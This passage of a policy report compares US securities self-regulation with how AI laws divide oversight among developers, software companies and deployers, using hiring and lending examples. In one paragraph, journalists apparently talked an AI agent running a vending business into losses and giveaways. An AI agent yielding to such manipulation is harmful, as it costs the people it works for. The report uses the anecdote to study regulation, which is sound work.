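# Lessons from financial self-regulation for dividing AI oversight between developers and deployers

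## Who does what in securities markets and in the AI supply chain

In the United States, several kinds of organization watch for misconduct in securities markets. Firms that trade for customers oversee their own staff and their customers' activity. Exchanges watch the trading on their markets. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, inspects the trading firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises all the others. Parts of this arrangement are about ninety years old.

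AI raises a similar problem of dividing responsibility. One company trains a model, a second builds a product on it, and a third uses that product to deal with the public, so lawmakers have to decide which of them must watch for harm. Some proposals from 2026 borrow directly from finance. For example, Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants Congress to set up an industry regulator for AI patterned on FINRA. How much of FINRA's structure suits AI depends on the roles firms play in each industry and what they can observe in those roles.

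### One share order, from customer to clearing

Suppose a customer uses a brokerage app to order 25 shares of XYZ Inc., the fictional company in FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025). The order goes to a broker-dealer (or broker), a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. The broker's systems check the order against the law and the firm's own policies, usually with no human involved. Then the broker decides where to fill it. The SEC's *Market Centers* explains that the broker may send the order to an exchange other than the one that lists the stock, or to a dealer away from any exchange. The broker may use an alternative trading system, which is a private venue where buyers and sellers meet, or a wholesale broker, which often sells the shares from its own inventory.

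If the venue finds a seller at $10, the customer gets a confirmation for $250 and the shares arrive within one business day. In the meantime, a clearing agency (for US stocks, chiefly the National Securities Clearing Corporation) works out what each firm owes the others across the day's trades, and the firms deliver the shares and cash they owe.

A broker holds the customer's name, account and history of orders placed through that firm, but no record of orders placed through other brokers. An exchange receives every order sent to its own market and can watch them interact from moment to moment, but the orders come from brokers and for a long time did not identify the customer. In *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule on trading records, the SEC complained that the records of FINRA and the exchanges did not show who had originated an order, or even that two sets of orders came from the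 same customer. The daily clearing report that the SEC used for first inquiries contained still less detail. It gave the number of trades and the volume in each stock, sorted by clearing firm, but not the customer or the time of execution.

These partial views matter because a manipulator can split a scheme, placing bait orders on one exchange through one broker and trading on another exchange through a second. Each firm sees only half of the scheme, and its half may look innocent. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) counted 29 registered exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems and hundreds of brokers that fill orders from their own stock, and said that over 40% of US equity volume trades away from exchanges. FINRA's chief economist, Sokobin (2026), reports in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* that off-exchange trading overtook exchange trading by number of shares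 for the first time in 2025, although exchanges still handle most trading by dollar value.

Regulators have two main ways to reconstruct trading activity. The older one is the "blue sheet", a trading record that identifies buyers and sellers and that brokers provide on request. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, which is a serious gap when the offense is placing a bait order that is never filled. The newer one is the consolidated audit trail, a central database to which brokers and exchanges report each order's origin, changes, rerouting, and execution or cancellation. It has been fully in operation since July 2024, and according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it is the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. But the SEC has allowed the database's operators to remove social security numbers,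 names, addresses and years of birth, so investigators can trace an order across markets but must still ask the broker whose it was.

### Self-regulatory organizations

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, the clearing agencies and the US exchanges are all SROs. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, runs a market as a business and is also required by law to police the brokers that trade on it. Alternative trading systems compete with exchanges to fill the same orders but are not SROs. According to the SEC staff memo *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015), an alternative trading system registers as a broker, joins an SRO such as FINRA, and has no duty to surveil its market or discipline its users. SEC rules forbid it to exercise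 self-regulatory powers. Two venues that do much the same thing for the customer can therefore have very different duties, depending on how they are registered.

Section 19(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, codified in *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets out the central duty. Every SRO must obey the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules, and "absent reasonable justification or excuse" it must also enforce compliance. An exchange or FINRA must enforce all three on its members and the people associated with them, while a clearing agency must enforce only its own rules. The SEC may relieve an SRO of part of this enforcement work, but otherwise an exchange that ignores its members' violations is itself breaking the law.

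An exchange's regulatory duty covers only its members. It can discipline a broker that passed on a manipulative order, but it has to leave the customer who devised the scheme to the SEC or prosecutors.

FINRA's members are brokers, and it runs no stock exchange. By Sokobin's count, it had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, with 639,723 registered representatives, the individuals it registers to deal in securities. Most of the firms are small, and only 155 count as large. FINRA examines its members, searches trading data for signs of misconduct, investigates, and brings disciplinary cases, wherever the member does business. About 375 members also belong to at least one exchange, so a single broker may answer to several self-regulatory organizations, none of which can give orders to another. FINRA points out that neither it nor any exchange could, on its own authority, require reports from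 all the firms that now report to the audit trail.

The system grew out of private clubs. Brokers in New York formed the country's first organized stock market in 1792, and by 1820 the New York exchange had a constitution and detailed bylaws, according to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the system. After the 1929 crash and hearings that exposed the exchange's failures to investigate manipulation, Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required exchanges to register with the SEC and made their self-policing a legal obligation. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes the practical argument of John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, that past a certain point direct government regulation becomes so ineffective that it is worth tolerating exchanges less diligent than one would wish. The Maloney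 Act of 1938 extended the idea to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became their SRO. Amendments in 1975 gave the SEC more power, notably by requiring exchanges to file their rule changes with it. The law did not generally require brokers to join the NASD until 1983. By then large firms had long been subject to both the NASD's rulebook and the New York exchange's. The SEC (2007) approved a merger of the two regulatory operations, partly to end this duplication, and the merged body opened as FINRA on July 30, 2007.

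### One AI product, from developer to the person affected

A single loan decision can involve three companies in the AI supply chain. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build products on. A software company buys access to the model, adds instructions and a set of lending rules, and sells the result to banks as an underwriting assistant. A bank uses the assistant to review a loan application and rejects it.

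Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe chains like this in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They call the software company the "deployer" and the bank the "user". This report uses "deployer" as the EU's AI Act does, to mean the organization that uses the system, here the bank. The Act's "provider" is whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name, which may be the developer or the software company. Real chains are often longer than the loan example, with several software companies working in sequence or side by side and a cloud provider supplying the computing.

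Knowledge is spread along the chain, much as it is in the market for shares. Developers know their model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not what other companies will do with it. The software company adapts the model to the setting where harm can occur, and is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The bank best understands how it will use the assistant and what the consequences of a mistake would be, but it may not know about weaknesses that the developer or software company has already found. The applicant had no part in building or deploying the assistant and sees only the refusal.

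Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may never learn of a risk. Upstream companies, meaning those nearer to the making of the product, may withhold what they know for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from how two components interact, and so appear only when the finished system is in use, where no supplier could have found it by testing its own part. This is a legal analysis that draws on earlier scholarship, not a survey of companies, and Microsoft, which sells both cloud services and AI products, helped pay for it. Still, the account is plausible on its face, and the third reason would hold even if companies shared everything they knew.

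What a developer can observe depends largely on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, all inputs and outputs pass through them. But the requests usually arrive under the software company's account, much as orders reach an exchange under a broker's name, so the developer may not learn that a bank is involved, let alone which applicant. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the software company can run everything on its own machines, and the developer then receives no inputs or outputs.

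AI agents make the supply chain harder to map. An agent is a system that takes a goal from its user, works out the steps and carries them out, for instance by making a payment. It can also use outside tools and other AI systems. So the companies involved in a loan decision may change from one application to the next, even after the bank has signed its contract, and may include suppliers that nobody at the bank chose.

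### Rough counterparts

A developer resembles two kinds of financial firm. Like an exchange, it can control who gets access, at least while the model stays on its servers. Like a company that designs complicated investments for others to sell, it knows things about how the product works that the seller may not. Deployers are closer to brokers because they deal with the public. A software company that builds a product on a developer's model and sells it to a bank has no good match in finance, because it is both a customer and a maker.

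| Securities markets | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, or maker of a financial product | Developer | An exchange is by law its members' regulator; a developer is not its customers' regulator |
| Broker | Deployer | A broker acts for the customer; a deployer may be making a decision about the person |
| Customer | Person affected | The customer chose the broker; the person affected may not know that AI was involved |
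| SRO, such as FINRA | No settled equivalent | The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, is voluntary and has no statutory powers |

Trades are standardized and recorded, and most uses of AI are not, which limits any comparison between the two. An order for 25 shares has a price, a size and a time, and brokers and exchanges report it in defined formats. That is why the audit trail could take in 154 trillion events in 2024 and computers could still search them for known patterns. A request to an AI model may be a paragraph of free text. A question about a toxin may be homework or preparation for a crime, and telling which can depend on who is asking and what else they have asked. They may have put those other questions to another company's model, and no common identifier links the companies' logs. Finance did not start out with a complete record either. A 1996 settlement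 with the SEC obliged the NASD to build an order trail for Nasdaq stocks, and the complete cross-market version took another 28 years. Lawmakers could order AI companies to keep comparable logs, but they would first have to decide what counts as one event in a long conversation or in hours of work by an agent. Finance has faced a smaller version of this problem with spoken dealings on exchange floors, which the SEC lists among the matters on which it has already changed the audit trail's requirements.

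The other difference is membership. FINRA's members are intermediaries, and most of its work, from licensing salespeople to arbitrating complaints, concerns how firms treat customers and handle their orders. Little of it concerns product design. The body that Thomas proposes would instead enroll the developers of the most capable models, perhaps a dozen companies. Some of these also deploy their models to the public through their own chatbots, but in the loan example the developer and the deployer are separate firms. An SRO built like those in finance enforces its rules on its members, so one made up of developers would have no direct authority over the software company or the bank. It could reach them only by requiring its members to put conditions in their contracts.

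## What AI law asks of developers and of deployers

A legislature, unlike an industry body, can put duties on any company in the supply chain, and lawmakers have assigned those duties in different ways. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, gives separate duties to the developer of a general-purpose model, the company that sells a system built on it, and the organization that uses the system. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that paired duties for developers and deployers, and replaced it two years later with a lighter one. California and New York bind only the developers of the most capable models.

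The AI Act takes its approach from European product-safety law. A company that sells a hiring system has to tell employers how to use it and keep track of how it performs. Unlike an exchange, which must discipline its members, the company does not have to discipline an employer that ignores the instructions.

### Providers of high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. A system is usually high-risk if its intended use is in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit. AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

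The provider, which sells the system under its own name, has the heaviest duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets them out. The provider must identify and reduce the risks that the system could pose in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must test the system before sale against measures fixed in advance, and build in automatic logs and a way for a person to oversee and stop the system. It must also write technical documentation to show the authorities that the system complies, and instructions for the deployer that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may cause harm and what human oversight it needs.

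For hiring systems and most other Annex III uses, the provider certifies its own compliance. No outside body has to check the system before it goes on sale.

After the sale, the provider must follow a plan for post-market monitoring, collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from deployers. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, which reproduces the rule, gives 15 days as the outer limit. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* lists shorter limits of 10 days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Serious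 incidents also include breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring can count.

### Deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for using the system, assign competent people with real authority to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must keep the system logs under its control for at least six months, though a bank whose assistant runs on the software company's servers may hold few of them. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

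If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend the system's use. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the Commission, says that the provider's reporting duties fall on the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

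Under a special rule in the AI Act, a bank meets its duty to monitor an AI system by following the internal-governance rules of financial law. The Act adds no further monitoring duty, so whether a bank has to look for failures specific to AI depends on those financial rules.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment covers which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the authority. The bank in the loan example would have to do this, but an ordinary private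 employer that uses AI to choose staff would not. It's hard to see why, since being unfairly rejected for a job can harm a person as much as being unfairly refused a loan.

### Developers of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which apply even if nobody uses the model for anything high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request. The developer must give separate documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties, though the developer can protect its trade secrets. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the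 content it used to train the model.

Article 53 gives the software company a right to this information, but not a bank or employer that buys the finished product. The buyer depends on what the software company puts in the instructions. Developers that release their models under a free and open-source license are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk".

That term covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the extra duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarizes them as four: evaluating the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; tracking and reporting serious incidents; and ensuring adequate cybersecurity.

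A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act copes with agents, developers following the code should test a model in conditions like those in which it will be used, for example as an agent with tools and a goal to pursue over many steps. Every developer that follows the code must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. These four risks do not include unfair hiring, so a developer could follow the code closely and still know very little about how its model treats job applicants.

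### How Article 25 moves duties from one company to another

A company's role can change after a sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does one of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
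3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the change makes it high-risk.

An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants is an example of the third case. The text mentions only in the case of rebranding that the companies may have allocated the duties differently by contract.

When a company takes over in this way, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. Access matters because it lets the new provider look for failures that the writer of the documentation had not found. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)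 shows that the amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this and uses the chatbot for hiring becomes the provider, with no right to assistance. This seems fair between the two companies, since the seller never offered its chatbot for hiring. Applicants are worse off, because the company now legally responsible for the chatbot may be unable to examine it.

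A disclaimer may protect sellers less than they hope. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. If those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, a line in the terms of service ruling them out would not be enough, and the seller itself would have a provider's full duties.

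Article 25 also covers suppliers when nobody has changed role. If a software company builds a high-risk system with another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that require an agreement, which previously named systems, tools, services, components and processes. It also made breaches of this paragraph of Article 25 punishable by fines, which gives a small software company some leverage over a large developer that is reluctant to negotiate.

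Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if they give the model away. It is unclear how this would work for an open-weight model, because its developer may never learn who has downloaded it. The license might have to serve as the agreement. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

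### When the duties start

Most of this does not apply yet. Under the Omnibus, the rules for Annex III systems, including those for hiring and credit, apply from December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2, 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Article 25 also moves to the new dates. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the rules on incident reports. But those rules cover only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the new dates.

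The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The EU will therefore have regulated these developers for more than two years before the high-risk rules meant for companies further down the supply chain apply.

Many systems will remain outside the rules even after 2027. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The Official Journal text extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a company that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could go on selling it unchanged for years. AI products rarely stay unchanged for long, however. Replacing the underlying model would often look like a significant design change, but the text does not settle that case. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the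 latest.

### Worked example: a hiring agent

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads job applications, looks up candidates' published work, ranks them and invites the best to interviews. The agent runs on another developer's general-purpose model. An employer in Ireland buys the agent and uses it under the software company's brand. All three companies entered the market after the rules took effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the December 2027 date applies to employment uses.

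The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer. The model's developer has the duties of a general-purpose model provider. Even if the software company fine-tuned the model on recruitment data, it would not usually take over the developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of that model only in exceptional cases.

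| Task | Model developer | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Documents its evaluations of the model; also tests for systemic risks if the model is in that class | Tests the finished agent before sale | Has no general duty to test, but checks the input data it controls |
| Monitor | Tracks serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk | Collects and analyzes data on performance throughout the agent's life | Monitors its own use of the agent, following the instructions |
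| Report | Reports serious incidents to the AI Office if the model poses systemic risk | Reports serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days | Tells the software company of a serious incident at once, then the authority |
| Stop | Has no specific duty to cut off the hiring agent | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls an agent that breaches the Act | Suspends use if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk |

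Now suppose the agent marks down applicants with career gaps, and so rejects many women who took time off to raise children. The employer's recruiter notices that few of these women reach an interview. The employer must stop using the agent and tell the software company and the authority. If the rejections have already broken equality law, this is a serious incident, and the software company must report and investigate it. The European Commission's *Article 73* then gives the authority seven days from that report to take appropriate measures.

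The employer is well placed to notice a strange rejection, but it may have only a few dozen applicants, which makes a pattern hard to prove. The software company can compare results across all its customers if its contracts let it collect them. If the fault comes from the model, the software company has to ask the model's developer for help, and the developer must provide whatever it promised in their written agreement. Only the developer could shut off every copy of the agent at once, at least while the model runs on its servers, but the Act does not require it to do so for a fault of this kind.

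If the employer had instead built the agent itself by giving instructions to a general-purpose chatbot, it would have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider. It would have to test the agent, write the technical documentation, run the monitoring plan and report incidents, probably with no employees who had done any of this before.

### Whether agents undo the division

Gardhouse and colleagues object that agents blur the roles the Act relies on. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's part is easy to identify. Agents fit none of these assumptions well, and they worsen what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem, in which knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. Making providers disclose what they know does not solve this problem, since some risks appear only when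 the finished system is in use.

They recount an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine business in its own offices. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its manager, did much better there. But at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote from two workplaces, and journalists may have tried harder than most customers to trick the agent. Still, good results in one office were a poor guide to results in the next, and a software company that tests a hiring agent on one employer's applicants has the same problem.

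In the Act's defence, it does not rely on disclosure alone. It makes the software company responsible for the finished hiring agent, however many suppliers contributed, and the company must test the agent even if a supplier discloses nothing. Several duties are meant to catch problems that nobody knew about at the time of sale. The software company must keep revising its risk assessment based on what happens in use, and its monitoring must, where relevant, cover how the agent interacts with other AI systems. The employer must stop using an agent that seems dangerous, even if nobody can explain the cause. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that the amended Article 25 partly addresses the problem. They also point out that it makes sense to tackle some risks in the model, for instance by limiting its ability to produce prohibited content, instead of expecting every downstream company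 to build the same safeguard.

This reply works well for a hiring agent built from parts the software company selected, but less well for one that can find and use outside services while it runs. Suppose the agent finds another company's background-checking agent online and sends it the finalists' names. The Act requires a written agreement with the supplier of any service used in a high-risk system, but the software company did not know this supplier existed. It could solve the problem by restricting the agent to a list of approved tools, and a cautious reading of its risk-management duty may well require that. The restriction would make the agent less capable, and competitors that read the duty less cautiously would not adopt it.

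*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise finds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated firm that uses the AI, but give other companies a share based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. This approach fits hard cases better than fixed roles do, but it is much easier to apply after an accident than before one, when each company needs to know what to test and whom to call. The Act's cruder division has an advantage for that purpose, though there will be no enforcement record until December 2027 to show how large that advantage is.

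### State laws and bills in the United States

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Developers had to give deployers documentation on the system's limits, training data and evaluation. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact every year, tell people about its use, and offer an explanation and an appeal to those they turned down. Both had to inform the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination, and developers also had to warn the deployers they knew of.

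That law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the yearly assessments. Developers still have to give deployers documentation, and deployers still have to tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions and offer human review. So Colorado still regulates both but has removed most of the duties to look for problems before someone complains. The objection that disclosure cannot cure fragmented responsibility applies more strongly to this law than to the EU's, because disclosure makes up much more of it. New York City's older law on hiring tools makes the employer alone responsible for an audit.

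California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier developers but not deployers. It defines frontier developers as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on those assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The biased hiring agent falls far below that threshold. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24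 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A deployer that witnesses a critical incident may report it through a channel open to the public but is not required to.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. It also creates an office to oversee frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

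The main bills in Congress also concentrate on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would subject frontier developers to federal evaluation but would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require developers to accept government evaluators on their premises and would make them liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Because that liability would still apply when other companies use the model, a developer would have a financial reason to care what a software company's agent does, even where no statute requires the developer to monitor it.

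## Who must control access to the market or the model

Well before 2010, brokers in US stock markets were legally responsible for every order that reached an exchange under their name, including orders their customers had sent. This liability did not stop some brokers from letting customers send orders that nobody at the firm had checked. In 2010 the SEC required brokers to control these orders as well as answer for them. Developers that sell access to their AI models are now in a similar position, and the brokers' experience gives some idea of what a duty to control access can achieve.

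### Sponsored access before 2010

Only registered brokers can be members of a US exchange and send it orders. Each broker has an identifier that marks its orders, and some brokers lent theirs to customers such as hedge funds. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the new rule, distinguishes two forms of this arrangement. With "direct market access", the customer's orders passed through the broker's systems before reaching the exchange, while with "sponsored access" they bypassed those systems. If nobody applied automatic checks before the orders arrived, the access was called "unfiltered" or "naked".

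Customers liked sponsored access because it was fast and kept their trading strategies confidential. It could also be cheap, because exchanges gave discounts to high-volume members, and a broker could qualify by pooling many customers' orders under one identifier. But a broker that offered naked access might not know which orders were entering the market under its identifier, and could not stop them. Some brokers simply accepted their customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

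The SEC did not measure how common this was and relied on press reports and letters from the industry. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that sponsored access made up 50% of average daily trading in US stocks, and naked access 38%. A Nasdaq executive said that sponsored access might exceed 15% of that exchange's volume. Lime Brokerage, which thought the risk "too large to ignore", gave a range of 10% to 38% for naked access. These estimates vary too widely to show how common the practice was, but even at the lowest estimate for naked access, a tenth of US stock trading had no automatic check before it reached the market.

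To show the danger, the SEC imagined a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In one real accident, in September 2008, mistaken orders from a single market participant briefly pushed Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC's answer was Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which brokers had to start following in July 2011. It covers every broker that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, even when the broker is trading for itself. The broker's systems must automatically block an order before it goes out if:

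- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to duplicate another order;
- it breaks a rule that has to be met before trading, such as a halt in that stock;
- the broker or customer is not allowed to trade that security; or
- it comes from a person or account that the broker has not authorized.

The broker must measure its exposure by the orders it has sent, whether or not they have become trades. Its surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades.

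These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from another company or use tools that an exchange provides, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer. Only the broker can decide to change the settings, and it must check for itself that the software works rather than take the supplier's word. A customer may add stricter limits of its own but may not build or run the broker's controls, because it would then be policing itself.

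Several brokers argued that exchanges were better placed to run some of the checks, since an exchange can treat all the orders it receives alike. The SEC still made brokers responsible in the first instance, because they are the exchange's members and bear the immediate financial risk of each order. Brokers are also better placed to enforce credit limits, because an exchange cannot see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. A broker that relies on checks at each exchange has to divide the customer's limit among the exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer with $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each, and cannot move any unused credit between exchanges.

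At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Some firms wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to certify instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the firm's most senior person to be responsible.

The rule has one narrow exception to exclusive control, which applies when the customer of the broker with market access is itself a broker. The first broker might see only the combined orders of the second broker's customers, while the second knows who they are and what each account has been doing. The first broker may then hand over specific regulatory checks by written contract, such as looking for insider trading or stopping a customer from trading a forbidden security, but it cannot hand over the financial limits.

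To use the exception, the first broker must investigate the second beforehand and have good reason to think the second can do the job better. It must then send the second broker its trade reports immediately and keep reviewing the second broker's work. If the second broker fails, the first is still responsible. Clearing and introducing brokers, whose contracts the next section describes, were already dividing duties in a similar way.

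The rule ended naked access on US markets. It also removed a speed advantage that some small brokers had been selling, a loss the SEC accepted. In 2025 the SEC moved to extend the rule's paperwork requirements, so the rule was still in force then.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, a year after the market access rule took effect, a software error cost the firm over $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

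The error was in a router, software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012, Knight was preparing the router for a new New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and determined when Power Peg stopped, but had not tested Power Peg again. The router's new code was meant to replace the Power Peg code, and it reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

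The router ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new software to seven of them and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to do so.

From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing customers' orders with the old code. It kept sending small orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began using the old code as well.

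In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so its mistake changed the prices other investors got.

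Knight ran several checks on orders before they reached the router, but it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, and exceeding that limit did not stop the router. Senior staff could watch the positions grow on a screen, but the screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. The prospect of losing that much had not led the firm to check its router, so it's doubtful that a larger fine would have.

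The rule had made the right firm responsible. Knight owned the router, risked its own money on it and could turn it off. But when its compliance staff reviewed the controls, they mostly listed the ones that already existed and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router went wrong. Eight senior employees and then the chief executive signed certifications, but because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Even a correctly worded certificate would have rested on the same incomplete review.

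Knight's failure shows that a firm can accept responsibility for a system, have strong incentives to run it safely, and still not know that an important check is missing. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the accident. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but this came only after the accident. A single failure is little evidence of how many others the rule has prevented.

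### Rules in the EU and India

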